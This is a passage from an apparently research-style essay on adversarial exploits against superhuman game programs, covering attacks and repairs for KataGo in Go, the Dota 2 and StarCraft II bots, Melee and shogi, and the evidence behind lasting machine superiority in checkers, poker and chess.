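Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They trained it on a million games between strong human players and tested it on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied. This design cut the attack's chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. Like Wu's first repair, it was a large improvement against an existing attack.

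The table gives the main results from Tseng and colleagues. The last column compares the compute used to train each adversary, including the earlier adversaries it was developed from, with the compute used to train the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Attack | Wins (program's visits) | Relative training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, unrepaired | Original cyclic | 97% (4,096) | 10% |
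| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary, bamboo joints | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
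| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The attack on the transformer took 467% of the compute used to train it. That percentage is high because the team had trained the transformer for only 563 GPU-days, and the total includes training the original adversary, which had already taken about four times that. Fine-tuning the adversary took another 409 GPU-days.

### Three ways to be robust

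Whether these repairs worked depends on what a robust Go program would be. Tseng and colleagues propose three standards.

A program is human-robust if an ordinarily skilled person could not improve its results by taking over some of its decisions. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in, so the person doesn't have to foresee the trap. The person gets no hindsight and must improve the results consistently and on purpose. Requiring the improvement to be deliberate excludes habits that help only by luck. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but happens to remove stones that an adversary might use later.

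This standard depends on which opponents the program faces. A program can lose to a much stronger one and still be human-robust if a person taking over would also have lost. The standard suits superhuman claims because it counts only the failures that people would avoid. Every program in the study fails it. Against the ring attacks, an amateur would capture the small group inside the ring before the ring was in danger, and against the gift attack, an amateur would not offer the gift. The team thinks an amateur would get these decisions right almost every time.

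Training-compute robustness is the least compute that anyone needs to train a successful adversary. For a program $\pi$,

$$R_p(\pi) = \min \{\, C(\alpha) : \Pr[\alpha \text{ beats } \pi] \geq 1 - p \,\}$$

where $\alpha$ is an adversary that uses no more compute per move than $\pi$, $C(\alpha)$ is the compute needed to train it, and $p$ is the share of games that $\pi$ may still win. With $p$ at 25%, the adversary has to win at least three games in four. An experiment can only put a ceiling on this quantity, because somebody may find a cheaper attack. There is also a ceiling that needs no experiment: at $p$ = 50% the cost can't exceed that of training $\pi$ itself, since a copy of $\pi$ wins half its games against $\pi$.

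The repairs increased the compute needed for an attack. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days to train, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary, and it won less often. But KataGo's own training compute had nearly doubled in the meantime, so the adversary still needed only about a tenth as much compute as KataGo. (Wang and colleagues had put the original figure at 14%, using a lower estimate of KataGo's compute.) Anyone who already had the earlier adversary needed far less than a tenth.

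Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. The team's standard was how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. None of the defended programs met this standard against the strongest cyclic adversaries. They needed more search to beat those adversaries than to beat their own copies.

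The programs did much better against the gift attack and the bamboo-joint attack, which fade quickly as the program searches more. These attacks did not depend on the adversary searching more than the program. At 512 visits, the program still lost between 55% and 91% of its games to the weaker adversaries after the team cut their search from 600 visits to 64. The same program can therefore make an error that no amateur would make, yet quickly correct it with more search.

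People can still carry out some of the attacks without a computer's help, though the repairs have made this harder. After studying the adversaries' games, Pelrine managed the gift attack unaided only when KataGo used a single visit, and failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. He needed more than 20 attempts to land one of the newer ring attacks against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. With the large oblong ring, however, he beat the same network on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The easiest of these wins was against the vision transformer, at 65,536 visits.

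### Why the attacker has the advantage

Over the nine rounds, defending took 282 GPU-days and attacking took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The defender has the advantage against a fixed attack, because the adversary's games supply plenty of examples of the same mistake and KataGo needs little training to stop making it.

Each adversary reveals little about the others. Wu pointed out in the comment on *Beyond the Board* that rings can differ in size, in how many liberties each group has, in whether the ring contains an eye and how big it is, and in whether the stones inside are alive. These features combine into an enormous number of situations. Once an adversary finds one or two that work, its training doesn't reward it for finding more, so the defender learns only about those. To a human player, the variations are much the same, and the same defence works against them all. KataGo's network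 does not reliably generalise from one variation to another, for reasons that are still disputed.

An adaptive attacker also chooses its strategy after the defender has been trained, and it needs to find only one variation that the defender can't handle. The defender's success against earlier adversaries was therefore a poor guide to how it would fare against a new one.

Since attacking was the slow part, Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding attacks would let a defender train on many more of them. They also suggest other forms of multi-agent training, which might lead programs to discover rings on their own, and defences that keep updating the program while an attacker probes it, so that the attacker no longer has the advantage of playing an opponent that doesn't change. The team did not test any of these ideas, so their results show that three natural repairs failed but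 leave open whether a better one exists.

The repairs helped most when KataGo searched deeply. Before them, no practical amount of search protected KataGo from the original adversary. After nine rounds, it won more than half its games against the strongest adversary at 65,536 visits, and an attacker starting from scratch could rarely beat it at 4,096. Someone who uses KataGo with plenty of search is safer than in 2022, especially from published attacks.

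### KataGo today

Wu gives a similar assessment in an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But Wu calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", and expects that some combination of a large enough ring and the right surrounding groups will still defeat the network.

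KataGo has changed a great deal since Tseng and colleagues tested it. In May 2024, its developers were already starting to release a larger and stronger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues left out because supporting it would have taken extra engineering. According to KataGo's training site, a bigger change came in 2026. The program gained support for transformers in July, and the main training run began switching its self-play to them in late August, the month of release 1.18.2. A transformer is now the strongest network on the site with a reliable rating. The developers wrote in September that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

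Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained adversary. In earlier experiments, neither switching to a transformer nor practice from ring positions removed the weakness, but nobody has published an attack on a strong transformer that has also practised from ring positions. The old adversaries would probably do badly against such a network. A retrained adversary would probably still find a way to win at moderate search, though it is hard to guess how often it would win or how much computing it would need.

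The site's ratings can't settle the question, because they come from games between KataGo networks, none of which is trying to build a ring.

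## What happened when other game programs met determined players?

Anyone can download KataGo and attack it for as long as they like. Other programs that beat leading players have usually run on their developers' machines, and outsiders have had at most a few days with them. Their findings depended heavily on how many attempts they got and whether they were looking for a trick.

### Dota 2, one against one

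In the video game Dota 2, two teams of players control "heroes" and try to destroy each other's base. Teams normally have five players, but some tournaments also hold one-on-one duels. In August 2017, OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced a bot that beat the world's top professionals at these duels under standard tournament rules. The bot had learned mainly by self-play, and had just beaten the former world champion Dendi on stage at The International, the game's biggest tournament. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot also beat Arteezy 10–0 that week, as well as the top one-on-one player, SumaiL, who lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable.

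OpenAI's Dota 2 bot had already lost a game that Monday to a professional called Pajkatt. The bot had trained with a few dozen sets of items, but none included an early magic wand, an item that restores health. Pajkatt bought one early and lured the bot into a fight. The bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added the wand to the bot's training. By Thursday, another professional, SumaiL, noticed that the bot was casting spells from where its opponent couldn't see it. This stops the opponent's wand from charging, a rule OpenAI's team hadn't known about.

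OpenAI also let players at The International try to beat the bot by any means. In more than 1,000 games, the players found three methods that worked.

The oddest tactic was creep pulling. Creeps are soldiers that the game controls. They appear in waves and march towards the enemy base, fighting whatever they meet. A player would walk past the bot's front towers to where its creeps appeared and get them to give chase. The player did this with wave after wave, until dozens of creeps were following them around the map. This left the bot's tower without creeps to defend it, and it eventually fell.

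Another method was to buy two cheap items that made the player much faster than the bot at the start. The player could then get a quick first kill, but had to use that lead to get a second. The third method was to hit the bot with three to five damaging spells in quick succession at the start of the game. This took a lot of skill, but the players who managed it had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, compared with about 10,000 for Arteezy.

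Creep pulling fits the definition of an exploit best, because it avoids the duel almost entirely. The spell attack is closer to ordinary good play. OpenAI expected that it could fix all three the way it had fixed the wand problem, but it moved on to the five-on-five game and published no fix. The claim that the bot beat top professionals still stands, but players showed in less than a week that it was not "unbeatable".

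### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's next system, OpenAI Five, played five against five, with a copy of one neural network controlling each hero. In August 2018 it played three games against a strong team that included four current or former professionals. OpenAI (2018) reports that Five won the first two. For the third, the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for Five. Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost in just under 36 minutes.

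The audience had picked Five's heroes to make it lose, so the game was a sort of worst-case test, but it didn't reveal a blind spot. Five rated its own line-up as poor, whereas KataGo predicted that it would win until shortly before it lost its rings. Good human players might well have lost with the same heroes.

Later that month, Five lost two games to professionals at The International, one in 51 minutes to paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, and one in 45 minutes to a group of Chinese stars (OpenAI, *The International 2018*, 2018). In earlier matches, each hero had its own invulnerable courier to deliver healing items, so Five could keep attacking without going home to recover. These games used the normal game's single, vulnerable courier, with which Five had trained for only six days. OpenAI did not blame the losses on this change and thought that Five mostly needed more training.

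OpenAI increased the training compute for its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, eightfold, and in April 2019 Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a demonstration that self-play can produce superhuman performance on a difficult task. But two games are very few to judge by, and the conditions were narrower than in normal professional play. The matches used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out several items that let one player control many units. Hand-written rules controlled Five's courier and the order in which it bought items.

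Berner and colleagues recognised that one win over the champions didn't show that Five could handle everything people might try. OpenAI (2019) had known that its one-on-one bot was exploitable and wanted to find out whether Five was too, so it opened Five to the public for four days in an event called Arena. There, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against Five. Five won 7,215 of them, and 29 teams won the other 42.

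OpenAI published a 99.4% win rate for Five, but 3,140 of those wins were games that the human team abandoned. Five won 4,075 of the 4,117 finished games, or 99.0%. People often quit when they were losing, but some quit for technical or personal reasons, so the true rate must be somewhere between the two figures. The choice between them hardly matters for average-case performance. However, the test looks less thorough because over two-fifths of the games stopped early, some of them before the main game had begun.

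The 99.4% in GamesBeat's headline, *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, is the share of games the bot won, not the share of players it defeated. About 99.1% of teams never beat OpenAI Five, but whether any team could beat it repeatedly matters more for judging its worst-case performance.

One team beat OpenAI Five ten games in a row with the same plan, according to ONE Esports. Its players spread out to attack along different paths and avoided the large group fights that Five excelled at. They stopped Five's creeps from reaching their base, because buildings are much harder to destroy when no enemy creeps are nearby. They also used invisibility, which Five handled badly, to attack buildings and escape. They then bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the central structure of Five's base, which Five was slow to defend.

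Luck can't explain the streak, because a team with a 1% chance in each game would essentially never win ten in a row. It is harder to say how much of the streak came from the plan and how much from the team's skill. The players who beat Five were very good, with an average rating of about 6,500. GamesBeat quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, as saying that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots. That is a fair description, even though players in Arena did find a repeatable way to beat Five. Players compared notes on Reddit and Discord throughout the event, and Five would probably have lost far more than 42 games if the plan had been easy to copy.

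OpenAI never fixed the weakness in public. Brockman said that Five could learn to deal with invisibility, but that more training would not improve its hand-written parts. OpenAI had already decided to retire Five from competition, and turned it off the day after Arena closed. A successor trained from scratch won more than 98% of its games against Five. Those games don't show whether the ten-win plan would have worked on the successor, because Five didn't play that way.

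### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. In January 2019, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* introduced a program that had beaten the professional player MaNa 5–0, after beating his teammate TLO by the same score. DeepMind called the program the first AI to defeat a top professional at the game.

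AlphaStar was a collection of agents, and neither player faced the same one twice, so they had little chance to look for a weakness. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, counts eleven agents across eleven games, including a later game that MaNa played live.

The first ten games also favoured AlphaStar because it could see everything visible to its units at once, while a person has to move a camera around the map. DeepMind credited the wins to better decisions rather than speed. Korzekwa examined the recordings and found six occasions on which AlphaStar averaged more than 500 precise actions a minute in combat for over five seconds. No human in the sample clearly matched that, and Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won because of its speed.

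MaNa won the live game, in which DeepMind used a new agent that had to move a camera. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) credits the win to careful scouting and a powerful army of Immortals, which beat an AlphaStar army made up mostly of one other type of unit. Korzekwa adds that MaNa exploited AlphaStar's obvious mismanagement of its army.

The new agent had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December, and it also had to control the camera. Korzekwa thought these handicaps were a more likely explanation for MaNa's win than a flaw the earlier agents shared, but such a flaw was hard to rule out, and one game isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

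DeepMind's next version made the search for weaknesses part of training. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league with three kinds of player. Main agents try to beat everyone and get extra practice against the opponents they find hardest to beat. Main exploiters try only to beat the current main agents, much as the adversary in Go tried only to beat KataGo. League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league.

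Unlike KataGo in the original attack, the main agents kept learning while the exploiters attacked them. Once a main exploiter was winning more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, the system saved a copy for those agents to practise against. It then reset the exploiter to an earlier network that imitated human play, which encouraged it to find a different strategy. Over 44 days, the league produced almost 900 players.

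In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1824. During the full training run, the main exploiters' results got worse, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit. This evidence is limited because exploiters reveal only the weaknesses they find, and outside players may find others.

The new version played on StarCraft's public ranking system, with a camera view and tighter limits on its speed. It reached Grandmaster, the top rank, with each of the game's three races, and rated above 99.8% of ranked players. This is a more modest claim than being better than any human, because the European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so roughly 180 of them rated higher.

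This time thousands of people might have played AlphaStar, but DeepMind hid its identity. The company stopped one round of testing when players worked out which account was AlphaStar's, and used several accounts in the next round to make identification harder. Anonymity makes a rating more accurate because opponents play normally, but it also prevents players from studying the program and trying again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

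AlphaStar seems to have had weaknesses that determined players could have exploited. Korzekwa describes recordings of games, played before the final version appeared, against accounts that players believed were AlphaStar. In these games, the AI sometimes trapped itself inside its base with its own buildings, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks, or stuck with a plan that was plainly failing. The Grandmaster claim has held up, but nobody has published a test of whether a determined opponent could beat the final version repeatedly.

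### Super Smash Bros. Melee

One simple exploit comes from a fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a stage. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained a network by self-play for two weeks and took it to two major tournaments. They report results against ten players ranked between 16th and 70th in the world. The network scored more knockouts than each of them, 65 to 36 overall.

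These results applied to one character on one stage, and the network played much worse when either changed. It also reacted in 33 milliseconds, while people need more than 200. Some scores come from very little play. The network beat one opponent by three knockouts to two, but a single tournament game lasts until one player has scored four.

Then one player tried crouching at the edge of the stage. The network stopped attacking, behaved strangely and eventually fell off the other side. The researchers suspected that it had never seen an opponent do this, since it had only played older copies of itself. Almost anyone could use this trick, whereas Pelrine needed a good understanding of Go to build a ring around KataGo's stones.

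To fix the weakness, Firoiu and colleagues trained six networks, each playing a different character, against one another for several days. None of the six showed the strange behaviour. The researchers then trained more networks against these six, and none of the new networks found a similar trick. The researchers "tentatively" declared the weakness resolved.

Their caution was sensible, because the newcomers were learning to play well, not specifically looking for tricks. Still, a learning program can find tricks without being told to. Some of the team's earlier agents had learned to beat the game's built-in opponent by standing near the edge and luring it into jumping to its death.

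### Shogi

Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Its professionals had unusually good opportunities to prepare against programs. Takizawa recounts in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)* how Kunio Yonenaga, a former champion who headed the Japan Shogi Association, prepared for his January 2012 match against the program Bonkras.

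The developer of Bonkras gave Yonenaga a computer with the program installed, and he played many practice games. The developer of Bonanza, a related program, told him that an unusual king move on his first turn would make programs of that family play oddly. The plan seemed to work for a while, as Yonenaga kept the program's pieces hemmed in, but Bonkras then broke through and won.

Professionals and programs met in a series of further matches. Takizawa's record of the games gives these totals:

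| Year | Professional wins | Program wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2014 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2015 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2016 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2017 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The professionals may have recovered in 2015 because they had learned the programs' weaknesses, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it. Each of the five professionals faced a different program, and a swing of two games between 2014 and 2015 could easily be chance. The recovery didn't last. A program called Ponanza won all four games in 2016 and 2017, the last two against Amahiko Sato, who held the prestigious Meijin title.

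Takizawa (2024) reports in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)* that shogi programs were far stronger than the top professionals by 2024. The claim that they are superhuman at ordinary shogi looks secure. The computer championships don't test whether somebody could train a weak program to beat a strong one, as in Go.

### What made the exploits possible

Like KataGo, the Melee network and the one-on-one Dota bot stayed the same while people experimented on them, so a player who found a trick could repeat it or tell a friend. AlphaStar's opponents didn't have this opportunity. In the earlier matches the agent changed after every game, and in the later ones opponents didn't know whom they were playing. The lack of a famous AlphaStar exploit is therefore weak evidence that none existed.

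Most of the tricks also involved something rare or absent in the program's training. The wand is the clearest example, because the bot soon learned to play against it after OpenAI added it to training. The same explanation is plausible for crouching and creep pulling, but less well tested. It doesn't explain some of Five's weaknesses, which lay in rules that its programmers had written by hand.

Even the most determined players play far fewer games than a computer can. Arena's 7,257 games were a serious test in 2019, and Five did well in it, but the adversary that learned to trap KataGo needed about a million games. Nobody has published a similar attack on Five, so Arena shows at most that people found Five hard to exploit in four days.

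The fixes for the wand and for crouching both seem to have held, while KataGo's fixes kept failing. The other programs may have been easier to fix, but KataGo's developers also faced opponents who kept training new attacks. Of the other programs' fixes, only the one in Melee had to withstand newly trained opponents, and those opponents were not trained to break it.

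## Which claims of machine superiority have lasted?

Although exploits have undermined some claims of machine superiority, those about checkers, poker and chess have lasted, some of them for decades. The evidence for these lasting claims ranges from a mathematical proof to a long history of failed attempts to beat the machine.

### Checkers

An early claim about checkers did not last. In 1963 a program by Arthur Samuel won a single game against a capable player, and people exaggerated the result until some believed that computers had "solved" the game. There was much better evidence for the superiority of Chinook, a program begun in 1989. In 1992 it narrowly lost a match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley withdrew from a rematch in 1994 because of illness and died eight months later. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any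 living player, but no further match could show whether it was better than Tinsley.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and gave a strategy for each colour that never loses from the standard starting position. A match against a human champion is therefore unnecessary, because even a player as good as Tinsley might draw with the strategy every time but could never beat it.

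Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions, too many to examine one by one, so the team worked from both ends of the game. Some programs started from the end and found the exact result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, which produced a database of 39 trillion positions. Others searched forwards from the opening until each line of play reached the database.

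The forward search could ignore most positions. A proof that Black can at least draw needs only one adequate move for Black in each position, but it must cover every reply White could make. The proof for White works the same way. The team estimates that the search took about 10<sup>14</sup> steps, and it needed to examine only 19 of roughly 300 possible three-move openings.

Because of this shortcut, the proof covers slightly less than tournament checkers. Tournaments choose the first three moves at random because players find the standard start dull, and the proof doesn't establish the result of every one of these openings. It also doesn't always show how to win after an opponent's mistake. In those situations, the claim that machines are better rests on Chinook's playing strength, which nobody seriously disputes.

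A calculation this long could contain errors. The team checked its results for consistency, compared the main lines with human analysis, and had independent confirmation of some parts. It also argued that an error 40 moves into the game would be very unlikely to change the result, because many other lines would have to depend on that error for it to do so.

### Poker with fixed bets

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and can combine them with up to five shared cards, which the dealer reveals in stages. Players bet at each stage, and a player who won't match a bet gives up the hand. Heads-up limit hold'em is the version with two players and fixed bet sizes.

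No poker strategy can guarantee a win or a draw in a particular hand, because the cards are random, but researchers can calculate how much a strategy would lose on average to the opposing strategy that beats it by the most. They usually measure this in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where a game is one hand. The big blind is a bet that one player must make before the deal, while the other must bet half as much. The players swap these bets after each hand, so someone who always folds loses an average of (1,000 + 500) / 2 = 750 mbb/g. A professional aims to win at least 50 mbb/g.

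Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe a program called Cepheus in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of a 2015 article. They computed its strategy with an algorithm that played against itself and recorded, at each decision, how much better each alternative would have done. The algorithm then favoured the alternatives that would have improved its results most. KataGo also learned from self-play, but only from positions that came up in its games, whereas Cepheus's algorithm went through every decision in the game 1,579 times. The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for more than two months.

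The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. If the big blind is a dollar, even a perfect exploiter would win only about a tenth of a cent per hand. Bowling and colleagues consider this small enough to call the game "essentially" solved, because luck would hide the loss. They imagine someone who plays the best response without error for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour. The result of one hand varies by about 5 big blinds (its standard deviation), so the smallest average win that this player could reliably distinguish from zero is

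$$1.64 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105$$

big blinds per game, or about 1.05 mbb/g. The factor 1.64 sets the standard of evidence at 95% confidence. Cepheus's worst-case loss is just below this threshold.

Bowling and colleagues also measured older programs, first against Cepheus and then against a best response. The table gives their losses in mbb/g.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to a best response |
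|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 0.986 |

The poker program Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008, although the best counter-strategy could have beaten it by almost five times the margin that a professional hopes for. Hyperborean 2009 did about as well as Polaris against Cepheus, a nearly perfect program, but the best counter-strategy could win nearly twice as much against Hyperborean. Results against Cepheus therefore revealed little about a program's weaknesses, because Cepheus plays to avoid losing rather than to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

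Cepheus has also played more than 3.5 million hands against visitors to its website, and it won 87 mbb/g from the best fifth of the regular players. Nobody knows how good those players were, but the claim doesn't depend on them, because the exploitability figure covers every possible opponent in this version of the game.

### Poker without bet limits

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, and the game has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. For years, programs simplified the game by grouping similar hands together and considering only a few bet sizes, then solved this smaller game and used its solution in the real one. In 2015, professionals beat one such program, Claudico, by an average of 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand (91 mbb/g).

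Nobody can compute an exact best response in the full game, so *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) uses an approximation called local best response, which takes little computation. It starts by treating all of the opponent's possible hands as equally likely. Whenever the opponent acts, it updates those chances using the exact probability that the opponent would act that way with each hand. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody will bet again after the opponent replies.

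Suppose the pot is $P$ and there is no bet to match. The expected gain from betting an amount $a$ is

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\,[\,w(P+a) - (1-w)a\,]$$

where $f$ is the chance that the opponent folds and $w$ is the chance of winning if the opponent doesn't. With a pot of 10 big blinds and a bet of 10, a 60% chance of a fold and a 30% chance of winning otherwise, the bet is worth 6 + 0.4 × (6 − 7) = 5.6 big blinds. If the hand would win 40% of the time without further betting, checking (declining to bet) is worth only 4, so the method bets.

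Lisý and Bowling used this simple player, local best response, to test strong programs from the annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. They found that each program could lose more than 3,180 mbb/g, which is more than it would have lost by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, matches between the top three had all ended with margins under 24 mbb/g. Most of the losses to local best response came from the way the programs grouped hands, because it could tell apart hands that they treated as the same.

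Local best response could look up how a program would play every hand it might hold, which people at a poker table can't do. That helps explain why the professionals won only 91 mbb/g from Claudico, a program of the same general type. The local best response figures measure how large the weaknesses were, but not how easily a person could have exploited them.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) applied the same test to a new program that recomputed its strategy at each decision instead of looking it up in the solution to a smaller game. The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

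| Program | Local best response wins (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |
| DeepStack | No winning method found |

Local best response lost to DeepStack by more than 350 mbb/g. That is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that DeepStack's exploitability is zero, because failure to exploit a program may reflect a weakness in the attack. Lisý and Bowling had also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes. When local best response used the same few sizes, it lost 536 mbb/g, although an exact best response limited to those sizes would have won 90. When local best response could choose among 56 sizes, it won 2,403.

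DeepStack also beat 33 professionals, by an average of 492 mbb/g over 44,852 hands. Only 11 of them finished the 3,000 hands they had been asked to play, and DeepStack beat ten of those by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, note that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game.

In January 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus played four professionals who specialized in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, it beat them by 147 mbb/g (thousandths of a big blind per hand), and it also beat each of them individually. The players competed for $200,000 in prize money, which was meant to encourage serious play.

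Libratus had a precomputed plan for the early rounds of betting and solved the later rounds in more detail during play. The early plan covered many bet sizes but not all, so Libratus rounded an unfamiliar bet to a nearby size. This left small errors that the professionals could probe. After each day's play, Libratus identified the bet sizes they had used most in the first betting round, gave priority to those furthest from any in its plan, and computed responses overnight, adding the ones that were ready by morning. Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked, contrasts this with the usual practice of looking for mistakes in the opponents' play, which can make a program exploitable if the opponents change strategy.

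The match is good evidence that Libratus was better than those four specialists, but weaker evidence of how exploitable any single version was. The professionals never played against an unchanged version for long, and Libratus could also vary its bet sizes from hand to hand.

Brown and Sandholm's article gives exact exploitability figures only for small versions of poker. In one with three betting rounds, solving the last round during play reduced exploitability from 346 to 72.6 mbb/g. In another, computing a response to an unexpected bet instead of rounding it reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb/g. Libratus distinguished every hand during play, so it should not have had the huge weakness that local best response tests revealed in older programs. It was therefore probably much harder to exploit than those programs, but nobody has calculated by how much in the full game.

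The small games also showed that it is risky to judge programs by their matches. Developers preferred an older way of solving the later rounds because it had done better in head-to-head play than safer methods, but in one of Brown and Sandholm's games it raised exploitability from 41.3 to 397 mbb/g.

### Chess: from Deep Blue to closed positions

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. People disputed the match conditions, and three matches between top players and programs in 2002 and 2003 were drawn, so it remained unclear whether machines were better. Programs running on ordinary computers then won clearly in 2005 and 2006. The 2006 match, against the world champion Vladimir Kramnik, was the last major one on even terms.

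Good players knew that chess programs, or engines, calculated short sequences of moves extremely well but were still worse at judging slow plans whose results lay further ahead than they could search. They therefore tried to close the position by locking the pawns together, which left the engine with little to calculate.

In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura used this strategy to beat Rybka, then the leading engine, in a game with three minutes per side. SamCopeland describes in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* how Nakamura closed the position and twice offered a rook for a less valuable piece. The game was heading for a draw, which the rules allow after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka made risky moves to avoid the draw and lost.

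A handicap match between the grandmaster Vadim Milov and Rybka 3 gives some idea of how much this weakness mattered. Milov lost one and drew one of the two games in which his only advantage was playing White. Rybka started the next two games a pawn down. The first was a draw, and the second was a "disaster" for Rybka after the position became closed, according to ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match*. As in the game against Nakamura, Rybka was biased against a draw, this time by a setting that made it value draws less. Closed positions were a problem for the engine, but these results don't show that a grandmaster could regularly use them to win slow games on even terms.

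Chess engines still misjudge some fortresses, defensive arrangements that the stronger side can't break into even with extra pieces. An engine may report a large advantage because extra pieces usually win, and its search may never reach a position that shows otherwise. But a fortress normally gives the weaker side only a draw, and a person first has to reach one against an engine that is better at almost everything else. Nobody appears to have published a reliable way to turn such positions into wins against a current engine in normal play. In Go, the program loses the ring of stones it misjudged, which is often enough to decide the game.

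### How large is the lead in chess?

Grandmasters now play engines that start without a piece. One is Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that volunteers have adapted for these odds games. Like KataGo, it combines a neural network with search. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that one version, starting without a knight, beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in 14 games, drew two and lost two. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. With the same handicap, an older engine, Komodo, had won only three of 21 games against grandmasters and lost ten.

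The time limit makes a big difference. In blitz, where each side has only a few minutes, Nakamura lost to Leela 14–2 when he started with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). In a slow match against Leela in January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had an extra knight and led 4–3 before the last game, so he could do no worse than draw the match (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

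The clearest slow-game result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Leela started without a rook in 31 games against players with an average rating of 2166, roughly the level of a strong club player. It won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed and ran up to 12 games at once. Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the project's odds bots, estimates that an even match at these time controls would need an opponent rated about 2400 with an extra rook, or 2600 with an extra knight. The world's best players are rated well above 2600, so they would probably beat Leela in slow games with an extra knight but would have little chance without one.

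These results slightly overstate the engine's general lead. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains that Leela's strange moves in odds games make sense as attempts to exploit opponents, much as a rock-paper-scissors player might stop playing randomly to exploit a habit. The odds bots specialise in recovering from bad positions against people, so their results don't directly measure the engine's lead in even games.

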